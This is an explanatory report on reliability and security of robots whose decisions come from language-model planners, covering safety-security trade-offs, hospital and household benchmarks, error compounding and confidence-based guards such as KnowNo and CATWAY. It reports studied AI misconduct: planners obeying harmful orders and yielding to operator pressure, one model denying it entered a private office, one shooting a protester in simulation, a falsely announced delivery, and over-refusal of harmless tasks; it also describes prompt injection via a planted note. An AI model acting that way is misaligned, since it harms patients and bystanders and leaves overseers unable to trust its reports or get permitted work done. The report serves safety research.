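# Reliability and security in robots that use large language models for decisions

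## How a language model controls a robot, and what reliability, safety and security require

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it is given. Since about 2022, roboticists have used these models to decide what a robot should do next. A person gives an order in ordinary words, the model turns it into a list of steps, and more conventional software moves the robot. A model used this way is called a planner. This approach is attractive because nobody has to program each task in advance.

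The drawback is that a language model makes mistakes in ordinary use, and outsiders can sometimes steer it with words. A builder has to deal with both problems in the same robot. Some measures help with both, while others help with one and make the other worse. Builders therefore need to know when a single design can serve both reliability and security, and when someone has to choose between them.

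### From the instruction to the wheels

A hospital robot might have a microphone, a camera, a wheeled base and an arm, and someone on the ward might tell it to "bring the medicine to the nurse". *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into planning, translation and execution modules and a feedback loop, with a perception module supplying the data.

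A speech recogniser turns the sound from the microphone into text, and a vision model turns the camera images into labels with positions, such as a white box on the counter and a person in uniform by bed 4. The robot stores the labels in its world model, a description of the places, objects and people around it. The planner receives the text of the order, the relevant part of the world model and the builder's list of available actions. It produces a plan: go to the counter, pick up the box, go to bed 4, hand over the box. The order didn't specify which medicine or which nurse, so the planner chose the white box and the person by bed 4 as the most plausible matches.

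A translator then converts "go to bed 4" into a function call with coordinates. Navigation software computes a path, and the motor controller compares actual wheel speed with commanded speed many times a second and corrects any difference. After each action, the perception module sends the new state to the planner, which can continue, retry or change the plan.

| Layer | Its part in the errand | Typical behaviour |
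|---|---|---|
| Speech and image recognition | Turns sound and pictures into words, labels and positions | Probabilistic |
| Planner | Turns the order and the scene into steps | Probabilistic |
| Action translator | Turns steps into function calls | Deterministic if it is a fixed table, probabilistic if a language model writes the code |
| Navigation and motor control | Turns calls into wheel and arm movements | Mostly deterministic, apart from wear, wheel slip and sensor noise |
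| Feedback | Turns the result into new input for the planner | Probabilistic, because recognition produces it |

Older robots used fixed pipelines throughout. Huang and colleagues date the change to systems such as SayCan, which combined a language model's knowledge with information about what the robot could physically do. They warn that the new planners fail in ways not seen in classical robotics. Builders can switch off a language model's random sampling so that identical input gives nearly identical output, but the benefit is limited because no two camera images are identical, people phrase the same order differently, and no specification lists the plan that each input will produce.

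The deterministic layers do not correct a bad plan. If the plan names the wrong bed, the motor controller drives the robot precisely to that bed. But these layers can enforce limits whatever the planner produces, such as a maximum speed near people. Many designs also add a guard for this purpose, a component outside the planner that checks the planner's inputs, plans or actions and can block or change them.

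### Four properties of one robot

Reliability means doing the intended task correctly, run after run, in ordinary conditions. For the hospital robot, it is the share of everyday requests for which the robot brings the right medicine to the right nurse. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) collects the usual engineering measures, including the probability that a system operates correctly up to a time *t* and the mean time to its first failure.

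Safety means causing no harm to people or property, whatever the cause of the fault. For example, the robot must not run into a patient who steps out of a doorway. Reliable parts do not guarantee safety. Gleirscher and Kugele point out that a mobile robot may kill someone even though no component has failed, because it cannot stop early for moving obstacles. A robot may also be safe but useless because it delivers nothing.

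Security means that the robot keeps to its intended behaviour when someone is trying to subvert it. If a visitor leaves a note on the counter telling robots to take the box elsewhere, a secure robot still delivers it to the nurse. If the robot followed the note, the note would be a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that the planner treats as an instruction.

Availability means being able to work when needed. If the robot is standing in the corridor after a needless stop when the nurse needs the medicine, it is unavailable. The standard definition of security that Gleirscher and Kugele cite includes availability, along with integrity (no unauthorised influence) and confidentiality (no unauthorised access), so someone who only stops the robot has still breached its security.

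Safety and availability can conflict, and a formal distinction by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport shows why. Safety properties require that something bad never happens, while liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. A robot that never moves will never drive into anyone, but it will also never deliver the medicine. Engineers look for a safe state, a condition the machine can enter on a fault without causing harm. Standing still is often a safe state, but a robot parked across a fire exit is a hazard.

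Many engineers use these words more narrowly or more widely than this report does. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) defines "safety" as the absence of unintended failures and "security" as the absence of malicious attacks. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015), a paper on industrial control systems, makes the same distinction but treats both as criteria of "reliability", a far broader sense than doing the task correctly. If safety covers harm from any cause, an attacker who makes the robot hit a patient has breached both its safety and its security.

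### An error has a rate, an attacker looks for the worst case

Let *e(x)* be the probability that the planner handles situation *x* wrongly. A reliability test estimates the average of *e(x)* over situations as they ordinarily arise. If the average is one in a thousand and the robot makes twenty deliveries a day, it will make a wrong delivery about every fifty days. Halving the average should halve the number of wrong deliveries.

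An attacker looks for the *x* with the highest *e(x)* among all those they can bring about. Suppose an odd phrase makes the planner fail nine times in ten. It adds almost nothing to the average, because nobody says it by accident, but its failure rate is the only one that matters to the attacker. An intelligent opponent therefore forces much the same change to a reliability requirement that Gleirscher and Kugele describe when discussing safety. Under a reliability requirement, the mean number of steps before the first bad event must exceed some number *n*. Replacing "mean" with "minimum" and letting *n* grow without limit turns this into the formal safety property that the bad event must never happen.

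The two professions' diagrams reflect this difference. Safety engineers have used fault trees since the early 1960s. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down to its causes through AND gates, where all the causes must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. Attack trees followed in the 1990s as the security counterpart. Kolb and colleagues explain that at an OR gate, a fault tree adds the probabilities of the causes and subtracts their overlap, while an attack tree takes the largest probability. With two independent causes of probability 0.1 and 0.2, the fault tree gives 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28 and the attack tree gives 0.2. The lower figure is no reason for reassurance, because it is the chance of success for someone who has already decided to attack, has picked the better route, and may be able to try again.

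For this reason, fault statistics do not carry over to attacks. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, even argue that the usual quantitative safety evaluations stop making sense once attacks are considered. One standard method scores each possible failure for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three. A security engineer can still use the severity score but not the occurrence score, because that describes how often parts break. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, add that the absence of an attack often reflects a lack of motive rather than a lack of means. Years without an incident are weak evidence of security, though they are decent evidence of a low error rate.

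Redundancy has the same problem. If two independent checks each miss one random error in a hundred, both will miss the same error about one time in ten thousand. That calculation no longer holds if a single input can defeat both checks, which is quite possible when they rely on the same language model or the same camera. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An attacker can also target the protective device itself. Nigam and colleagues describe an airbag that inflates only after a "voter" has compared several independent sensors. The voter makes accidental inflation less likely, but tampering with it can bring the hazard back.

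Planner errors do not fit neatly into engineers' older distinction between random and systematic faults. Random faults come from ageing or interference in hardware, and systematic faults come from mistakes in development. Gleirscher and Kugele report a widespread view that software behaves randomly only if its inputs are random or the electronics it runs on fail. A planner's errors originate in its training, which makes them look systematic, but across varied orders and scenes they occur at a rate that only tests can establish. It is reasonable to treat them statistically, as reliability researchers already do when they model how often development defects show up in use.

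### Four relations

Engineers had classified the possible relations between safety and security well before anyone connected a language model to a robot. *Disentangling the relations between safety and security* (2009) described interactions ranging from reinforcement to strong antagonism. The usual list is conditional dependency, mutual reinforcement, antagonism and independence. Li and Hankin credit this list to Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou's *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (2010), while Kolb and colleagues credit it to a survey by Kriaa and colleagues. The 2010 paper has the better claim, because the survey appeared in 2015 and had Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou among its co-authors.

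Under conditional dependency, one property holds only if the other does. Li and Hankin model a pipeline with a pump, a valve and two pressure sensors. In their example, keeping the pump and valve running is safe only while the system is secure, which requires that no attacker is jamming the links between the control units. The hospital robot's safety depends on security in the same way, because the robot cannot be relied on to stop for a patient if an outsider can alter the distance readings.

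Mutual reinforcement means that a measure taken for one property also strengthens the other. Machines often attach a checksum to each message so that the receiver can detect accidental corruption. A message authentication code does this too, and because it uses a secret key, it also detects deliberate changes. Nigam and colleagues conclude that a system with the code can do without the checksum. Between a robot's planner and its motor controller, the code could detect both corruption from electrical noise and forged commands. It would not detect a planner's mistake or a successful prompt injection, because in both cases the message really does come from the planner and has not been altered.

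Independence means that a measure for one property does not affect the other. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber‐physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives explosion-proofing as an example. For the robot, it might be a softer bumper. The category is useful mainly as a warning that a thorough safety review may leave security unchanged.

Antagonism is a conflict between safety and security requirements. The textbook example is a door, such as a powered door on a hospital drug store, which should unlock in a fire so that people can get out but stay locked against a thief. Kolb and colleagues draw their version as a fault tree, in which a fire and a locked door together are enough to produce the unwanted event, while a burglar needs the door to be open. Releasing the lock only on a fire signal moves the conflict to the question of who can produce that signal,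 because people have set off fire alarms in order to release such locks.

A robot's stop command has the same structure. A patient with a foot under the wheel must be able to stop the machine at once and cannot be expected to log in. But if the robot obeys every stop command, any stranger can halt it in a corridor and prevent it from delivering medicine. Restricting the command to staff protects availability but leaves the patient unable to stop the robot. It may also slow down legitimate users, since authentication delays access to a safety-critical function, as Sun and colleagues note. Authentication therefore reinforces safety on a drive command but is antagonistic to it on an emergency stop. Whether security helps or hurts safety depends on the particular measure and where it is applied.

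Conflicts can also arise by accident. In Li and Hankin's pipeline model, a backup reflex can shut the line down even when an attacker has jammed the main links, but a security patch inadvertently blocks it. To detect such cases, they give each state of the system a safety degree, which is the number of "safe" conditions it satisfies minus the number of "unsafe" ones, and a security degree calculated the same way. A change that raises one degree is a conflict if it lowers the other and reinforcement if it doesn't. This method finds trade-offs automatically, but someone still has to decide which conditions matter more, because it counts them all equally and preventing a late delivery could offset a crushed foot.

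The same four relations apply to reliability and security. A guard that compares each plan with the hospital's rules may catch both the planner's mistakes and injected orders. But if it is strict enough to stop every suspicious order, it may also refuse many ordinary ones.

### Analysing the two together, or separately but in step

One reason to analyse safety and security together is that a connected safety-critical system is not safe if it is not secure, as Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević write in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*. Nigam and colleagues add that when the safety and security teams meet only late in development, few remedies remain for the conflicts they find, such as a security mechanism that adds more delay than the safety argument allows. Early contact also saves work, because security testers can use a fault tree to see which single failures would be catastrophic and start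 there. The joint model in *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* goes further by ranking the risks that lead to a safety problem, whether their cause is accidental or malicious.

Safety practitioners seem to accept that safety depends on security more readily than they act on it. In *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), a survey with 95 respondents on this topic, they agreed that this dependence exists, but also that safety and security professionals rarely interact when they set requirements or assure a system. They reached no consensus on whether security depends on safety.

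Johnson and Kelly agree that it is dangerous for safety and security teams to work in isolation, but they doubt that a single merged method is the solution. No merged method had been widely adopted when they wrote, and they think this is because such methods ignore the real difficulties. Safety teams tend to be large and established, while security teams are small and cannot attend every meeting. Safety engineers value openness, but secrecy can be a legitimate security control, and a transparent safety argument may show an attacker where the system is weak. Several major security patches may also be released before one full joint analysis is finished. Johnson and Kelly propose instead that each profession assure the system by its own methods, and that the teams exchange information about risks at fixed synchronisation points.

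Both camps want conflicts found early, and they differ mostly on who does the work and how often. The argument about patches looks especially strong for robots with language-model planners, because a new version of the model can change all of the robot's behaviour at once, and an analysis that takes months will probably describe a planner no longer in use. However, synchronisation points catch only the conflicts that somebody thinks to raise.

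Neither approach can rely on a settled theory. Safety and security engineers have borrowed methods from each other for decades, and *Cross-fertilization between safety and security engineering* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2013) cites 201 references in reviewing this exchange. Yet Kolb and colleagues compared fourteen modelling methods and found that they combined existing techniques without adding any construct for the interaction between safety and security or any measure of the trade-off. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* proposes settling conflicts through defence in depth, the layering of several protections, which both professions already practise. This works only to the extent that the layers do not share a weakness.

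The most recent large review, *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), covers 213 publications. Researchers have studied the effect of security on safety far more often than the reverse, and they have focused on harmful relations between the two and rarely analysed synergies. The older literature is therefore a good guide to how a security measure can impair a safety function, but much less helpful for designing one mechanism that does both jobs.

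## Hospital and household tests: how language models err with no guard around them

A guard adds cost and delay and sometimes blocks a harmless order, so a builder first wants to know how often the planner makes mistakes without one. Some researchers give planners orders that no robot should carry out and count how often they comply. Others give planners ordinary errands and record what goes wrong.

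### Harmful orders in a simulated patient room

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 72 language models as planners for a mobile robot that assists patients and nurses. The patient room exists only as structured text listing three patients, a nurse, a visitor and the equipment, with their positions. The planner receives this text, a description of the robot's role and a list of 11 skills, such as going to a place or picking up an object. It then gets one instruction and either refuses or names a skill in a fixed format. A mock server reports that the skill worked, and the planner can continue. Since nothing physical moves, a bad result can only come from the planner's decision.

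The 270 harmful instructions fall into nine categories of 30 each: delaying an emergency response, manipulating medical devices, stealing supplies, obstructing staff, damaging the building's equipment, breaching privacy, mistreating patients medically, physically abusing patients and discriminating between patients. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them. It refused to write three of the categories even after five attempts, so Nakao and Takemoto used a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write those. GPT-5 then confirmed that every instruction broke at least one of the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics.

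Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. The violation rate is the share of answers in which GPT-5.4 found at least one broken principle. It does not measure how often hazards occur, because the simulation stops before any plan is carried out.

The average violation rate was 54.4%, and 37 of the 72 models exceeded 50%. The best model scored 6.3% and the worst 98.1%.

| Model family | Mean violation rate |
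|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 28.0% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 36.9% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 63.4% |
| Gemma (Google, open-weight) | 64.4% |
| Llama (Meta) | 80.7% |

The median was 23.7% for proprietary models, which run on the developer's own servers, and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The main proprietary exception was the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 93.3%.

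Among the open-weight models, larger and newer ones had lower violation rates. An increase of one standard deviation in size (on a logarithmic scale) went with a rate about 10 percentage points lower, and the same increase in newness with a rate about 13 points lower. Once Nakao and Takemoto controlled for both, model family explained almost no additional variation. That result rests on only four families, and Llama models had high rates even at 70 billion parameters, so developers' training choices may still matter.

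In most model families, the planners obeyed more often when the order was to delay an emergency response or change a device's settings than when it was to steal or smash something. An order to drop the alarm panel on the floor is plainly wrong, but an order to raise the oxygen on a life-support machine could come from a doctor, and it is harmful mainly when the speaker isn't authorised to give it. The planners had no way to check authorisation, so part of the violation rate reflects missing information that better training cannot supply.

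Extra medical training did not consistently lower violation rates. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medically trained models with the general models they were built from. Seven had lower violation rates than their counterparts, about what chance would give, and the average difference was 3.4 points. The UltraMedical models improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models got worse. A plausible reason is that training a model to answer clinical questions rewards it for doing as it is told.

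A defensive prompt called Self-Reminder helped a little more. It tells the model to be a responsible AI in sentences added before and after the instruction. On the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, it lowered the average rate from 90.1% to 84.6%, which is still too high for a robot on a hospital ward.

GPT models wrote, checked and graded nearly everything in this benchmark, and the two researchers compared only 45 answers with their own judgement. A shared bias could shift individual scores, especially those of OpenAI's models, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly fifty points between proprietary and open-weight models.

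### Caution and usefulness

A planner that refuses everything would have a violation rate of zero. To check for this, Nakao and Takemoto had GPT-5.4 rewrite each harmful instruction as a harmless one of similar length and structure, then measured how often each model refused the harmless versions. This over-refusal rate corresponds to a guard's false alarm rate. It averaged 11.9% and was below 10% for 44 of the 72 models.

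Across all 72 models, how often a model obeyed harmful orders was almost unrelated to how often it refused harmless ones (a rank correlation of −0.10, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off). Nakao and Takemoto conclude that safety and compliance on harmless tasks are largely independent. But within the two most cautious families, the versions that obeyed fewer harmful orders also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%.

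Both results make sense if refusal depends on how well a model tells harmful orders from harmless ones and on how suspicious an order must look before the model refuses it. Better discrimination lowers both error rates, while changing the threshold lowers one and raises the other. Models from different developers and years differ in both respects, so no overall trade-off appears, but models within one good family may differ mostly in the threshold. Nakao and Takemoto did not test this explanation, and seven models is a small sample. If it is right, builders who have already picked a model and can only make it more or less cautious still face a trade-off, even though none appears across the market.

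In one extreme case, Self-Reminder's added sentences raised the over-refusal rate of MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, from 7.0% to 96.3%, so a robot with that planner would be nearly useless on the ward.

### Errands with no hostile user

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs (2025) put language models in charge of a real robot, a small wheeled base with a camera and a laser scanner but no arm. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, consult a map and exchange messages with people. The researchers divided the job of delivering butter into five partial tasks, such as finding the delivered packages and working out which bag held the butter, and added the complete delivery as a sixth. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people who knew neither the tasks nor the building steered the same robot with the same tools.

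The people completed 95% of the tasks on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. With five attempts per task, the order of those three means little, but their gap from the human score is far too large to be luck. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robots, completed 27%, so robot training, like medical training, did not bring the expected benefit.

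*Before We Trust Them* (2026), which first circulated as *Safety Not Found (404)*, tests single decisions in isolation. Han, Seo and colleagues gave models maps drawn in text characters and asked for a route. They also described a fire and asked which of four directions to take. They repeated each prompt 100 times. In the harder fire scenario, the person also mentions important thesis materials elsewhere in the building.

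GPT-5 drew a valid route every time on all three fully specified maps. GPT-4o succeeded in 80 of 100 runs on the easy map but in none on the other two, so its good score on the simple case did not predict its failure on the harder ones. In the fire scenario, GPT-5 chose the exit in all 100 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in 67, and in 32 it sent the person to the professor's office to fetch the papers. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the exit every time, although it did very poorly on the harder maps.

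### What goes wrong, by mechanism

Some failures begin when a model matches words to objects incorrectly. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six current models harmless instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. In one scene, the mug the operator wants is only a picture on a monitor, and a robot arm that tries to grasp it damages the screen. This happened in 30 of 60 simulated runs. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built 91 hazardous household scenes and had to tell the planners that everything in the images was real. Without that instruction, the planners often labelled a baby as a doll before acting on it.

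Poor distance estimates can ruin an otherwise sound plan. In one scene from Chang and colleagues, a robot is told to close a microwave, but a cat is sitting in the path of the door. GPT-6 Astra identified the danger when asked about it and planned a movement to avoid the cat, but the robot still hit it. Sharrock and colleagues report a similar failure on stairs. To warn them about the steps, a planner moved the robot closer to take a photograph and drove it over the edge.

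A robot can also act on outdated memory. One *Butter-Bench* task sends it to a person at a marked place on the map, but the person has moved. The robot should notice through its camera that the spot is empty and ask where the person is. All six models failed all five attempts, while the human operators never failed. The hospital robot, making the same mistake, would leave medicine at the bed of a patient who went to surgery an hour ago. Storing the time of each observation in the world model would at least let the planner see that an entry is old.

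In the fire scenario, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave different answers to the same input. Some variation was to be expected, because Han and colleagues left random sampling on. With sampling off, the model would probably choose the exit every time for that exact prompt, since that was its most frequent answer. Testing with sampling off can therefore make a planner look more consistent than it will be on the ward, where the wording varies.

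Confident guesses about missing information are harder to spot because they look like any other answer. In one of its 100 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the person in the fire to a server room that was not in the scenario. When Han and colleagues asked models which of two images, (a) or (b), completed a sequence, some answered (c). In *Butter-Bench*, Grok 4 announced a delivery and began docking six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter.

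GPT-5 did better on a map with unknown cells. It stated its assumption that they were impassable, and in 27% of runs on a map where this assumption blocked every route, it correctly reported that no path existed. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up on identifying the butter bag after losing its bearings. *Butter-Bench* counts this as a failure, but a nurse would prefer a robot that gives up to one that brings the wrong medicine. Deciding whether a robot should ask or act requires measuring the planner's confidence.

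The last mechanism is obeying harmful requests, which models do more often when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models refused 73% of harmful requests in ordinary text and 84% when the text described a robot, but only 18 to 25% when they were controlling one in simulation. Six of the models also ran a physical robot, and they refused in 18% of 612 trials. The models refused most of the same requests in text when given the same list of objects, so a lack of information does not explain the lower refusal rates.

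Models in Alt's tests also went ahead after recognising a hazard, having flagged it first in 73% of the unsafe episodes. When a model declined, Alt's simulated operators pushed back, first with reassurance and then by appealing to their own authority. Models gave way about twice as often when they controlled a robot as they did in chat.

A false report can hide any of these errors. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six simulated everyday scenarios. In 62 of 100 runs of one scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure does not predict how often this happens in real use. But staff who rely on the robot's account of its errand need another record of where it went.

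An outsider can cause several of these errors without touching the software, by moving objects or placing a misleading picture in front of the camera.

### Twenty decisions in a row

Small error rates add up over the many decisions in an errand. If the hospital robot makes twenty decisions per delivery and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a delivery without mistakes is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. Almost one delivery in five would contain a mistake. To complete 99% of deliveries without one, the planner would have to be right about 99.95% of the time at each step.

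Real errors are seldom independent. Glare on the camera lens, for instance, can affect a whole run. If the error rate per decision is 10.5% in one run out of twenty and 0.5% in the rest, the average is still 1%, but the share of faultless runs rises to 86% because the mistakes cluster in fewer runs. In the extreme case, a single cause makes all twenty decisions wrong in one run out of a hundred and the other runs have no errors, so 99% of runs are faultless.

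This helps the average but hurts nearly everything else. In the runs with glare, only 11% of deliveries have no faults. If every robot in the hospital uses the same model, they may all fail in the same hour.

Recovery changes the figures more. If feedback after each action reveals nine errors in ten, and the planner can then try once more with the same 99% chance of success, the error rate per decision falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and 98% of runs succeed. Some decisions allow no second try, such as handing a patient a tablet that the patient swallows. If two of the twenty decisions are of this kind, the success rate is 96%. Those two decisions account for about half of the remaining failures, so a builder with money for only one extra check should spend it on them.

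| Assumption, with an average error of 1% per decision | Runs that end without an uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no recovery | 82% |
| Errors concentrated in one run out of twenty, no recovery | 86% |
| One cause ruins a whole run, no recovery | 99% |
| Independent errors, feedback reveals 90%, one retry | 98% |
| The same, but two decisions allow no retry | 96% |

The calculation with retries assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. If the planner misread a label because the print is faint, it will probably misread it again, so a retry needs a different camera angle or help from a person. *Butter-Bench* has examples of repeated attempts that succeeded and of failures that ruled out another attempt, such as going down the stairs. Some planners kept aiming straight at a target behind a wall, and the robot reached it by accidentally drifting around the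 corner.

### Whether a better model improves both goals

On average, newer models do the task better and cause less harm. Ability has improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. On these, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

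Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, with a chance to practise first. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model reached its goal in every navigation episode, which suggests that getting lost, which was common in *Butter-Bench*, is now much less of a problem. Handling objects is still difficult. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

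The best new models also look safer in some tests. In SayDo, Alt asked the six models in chat what a robot should do, and also had them control a simulated arm. The share of unsafe episodes was 14% in chat and 47% with the arm. The three open-weight models account for the whole increase, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested a simulated delivery robot that carried a weapon it did not need. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who blocked the entrance, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

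Other results are less reassuring. Ten of the twelve planners that Chang and colleagues tested judged more than 87% of the dangerous instructions risky when asked, but only two of them refused in more than 70% of episodes when they controlled the robot. Some of the instructions deliberately disguised the danger, so the test is harsher than everyday use. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused in none of their 201 physical trials, whereas Alt found low failure rates for closely related models. The interface may explain part of the difference, because Alt's planners chose among named skills and had a command for speaking to the operator. If so, a safety score applies only to a model combined with its particular control software, and a builder who changes either has to test again.

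Better task performance can increase harm. Chang and colleagues also tested models that convert camera images directly into arm movements. These caused little harm because they could rarely do the tasks. After further training on demonstrations without hazards, they completed more of the safe tasks but caused more harm in the dangerous scenes. Models can also be too cautious. Alt had to discard 40 episodes because both GPT models declined an ordinary transfer of laboratory material, during which the hazard was supposed to arise.

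The evidence on security is even thinner. Nakao and Takemoto used plain harmful orders and leave open whether the proprietary models would keep their advantage against someone actively trying to get around their refusals.

Many hospitals cannot simply buy the safest planner, because rules on patient data often restrict what they may send to an outside company. This pushes them towards open-weight models that run on their own computers. In the health attendant benchmark, the median violation rate of these models was about three times that of proprietary models. In SayDo, they were also the ones that became more dangerous when they moved from chat to controlling a robot arm.

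## CATWAY: when a robot should act, ask or refuse

A hospital that cannot buy the safest planner can still decide how far to trust each answer from the one it has. The robot could act on the easy orders and ask a person about the rest, but this requires a meaningful measure of the planner's confidence.

### KnowNo and the prediction set

KnowNo was an early attempt at this, and later planners such as *CoFineLLM* (2025) still follow its procedure. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that has to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. The planner first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The planner then picks a letter, and the software reads off the probability the model gives to each one. Multiple choice avoids comparing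 the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

These probabilities are not reliable, so KnowNo corrects them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any confidence score into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. The builder collects *N* example situations, marks the right option in each, and computes the score 1 − *f*, where *f* is the planner's probability for the right option. The builder then sorts the scores from low to high. For a tolerated failure rate ε, the threshold *q* is the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new situation, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

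With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 341st lowest score. A new situation's score is equally likely to fall in any of 401 places among the old ones, so the probability that it is no higher than the threshold is at least 341/401, just over 85%. The prediction set contains the right option whenever the score is within the threshold, and this minimum probability is called the coverage guarantee. If the set holds one option, the robot acts on it. If it holds several, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one or stops the robot.

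The guarantee holds even for a poor planner, because its larger sets make the robot ask more often. In a kitchen task, Ren and colleagues set a target success rate of 85%. Their usual model met it by asking for help in 67% of cases, while GPT-3.5 needed help in 86%. In 50 trials with a real arm that sorted toy food, the target was 75% and the robot succeeded in 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked. It asked at least once in 92% of the trials. The orders were deliberately ambiguous, so the robot should ask fewer questions on an ordinary ward.

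### What the guarantee assumes

The argument about the 401 places depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that nothing would distinguish the new situation from the calibration examples if they were all shuffled together. This assumption fails in ordinary robot use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds to detect failures in a two-armed robot, warns that successive measurements are correlated and that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour shift the data. Conformal guarantees then no longer strictly hold.

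Changes to the planner can also break exchangeability. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) identifies changes in how a model runs, such as its sampling temperature or numerical precision, as a separate cause. A hospital that compresses an open-weight model to fit its own computers should therefore calibrate the compressed version.

Ren and colleagues solved one problem of this kind. In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not interchangeable. Their method therefore treats the whole task as one example and scores it by the planner's lowest confidence in a correct step.

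Other limits matter more for safety. Coverage is an average over situations, so it can be 85% overall but much lower on the night shift. The method also treats all errors alike, although fetching the wrong soda matters less than heating a metal bowl. Finally, the robot can only act or ask, which leaves refusing to the person.

### Four conditions and a price for each error

CATWAY (Derner, 2026) is a guard that decides whether a robot should act, ask or refuse. It assigns each instruction to one of four conditions, using thresholds derived entirely from the losses that errors cause. The robot should act on a clear instruction, which is feasible and permitted and has one sensible reading. It should ask about an ambiguous one, which has several readings that lead to different actions. It should refuse an infeasible one, which needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks. It should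 also refuse an unsafe one, which breaks a safety rule or comes from someone not entitled to give it. An instruction that is both unsafe and infeasible counts as unsafe.

The guard prompts the planner ten times, with random sampling on, to choose which condition applies, given the instruction and a description of the scene. The ten answers count as votes. In one more answer, the planner rates the instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula with eight fitted numbers per condition, combines the votes and ratings into a probability for each of the four conditions, and these add up to 1. Derner fitted it on 432 labelled household instructions. The probabilities are meant to be calibrated, so that about nine in ten instructions given a 90% probability of being clear are clear.

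The operator supplies the loss matrix, a table that assigns a loss to each action in each condition. Derner describes these values as a stated preference, not an estimate of real damage.

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For each action, the guard multiplies each of the four losses by its probability and adds the results. It picks the action with the lowest expected loss. If that action is to ask, the person's reply is added to the instruction and the planner answers the same questions again. The guard then chooses between acting and refusing.

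Suppose the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear, with probability *p*, or unsafe, with probability 1 − *p*. Acting has an expected loss of 20(1 − *p*), and asking has one of *p* + 2(1 − *p*). Acting is better when

20(1 − *p*) < *p* + 2(1 − *p*), so 18(1 − *p*) < *p*, so *p* > 18/19.

The robot acts only if its confidence, *p*, is above about 94.7%. It refuses when *p* is below 40%, because the expected loss from refusing, 4*p*, is then lower than the loss from asking. Between 40% and 94.7%, it asks.

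When all four conditions are possible, the robot's decision depends on the kind of doubt as well as the amount. For example, both instructions below are under 94.7%, but the robot acts on one of them.

| Probabilities (clear, ambiguous, infeasible, unsafe) | Act | Ask | Refuse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 3.75 | Act |
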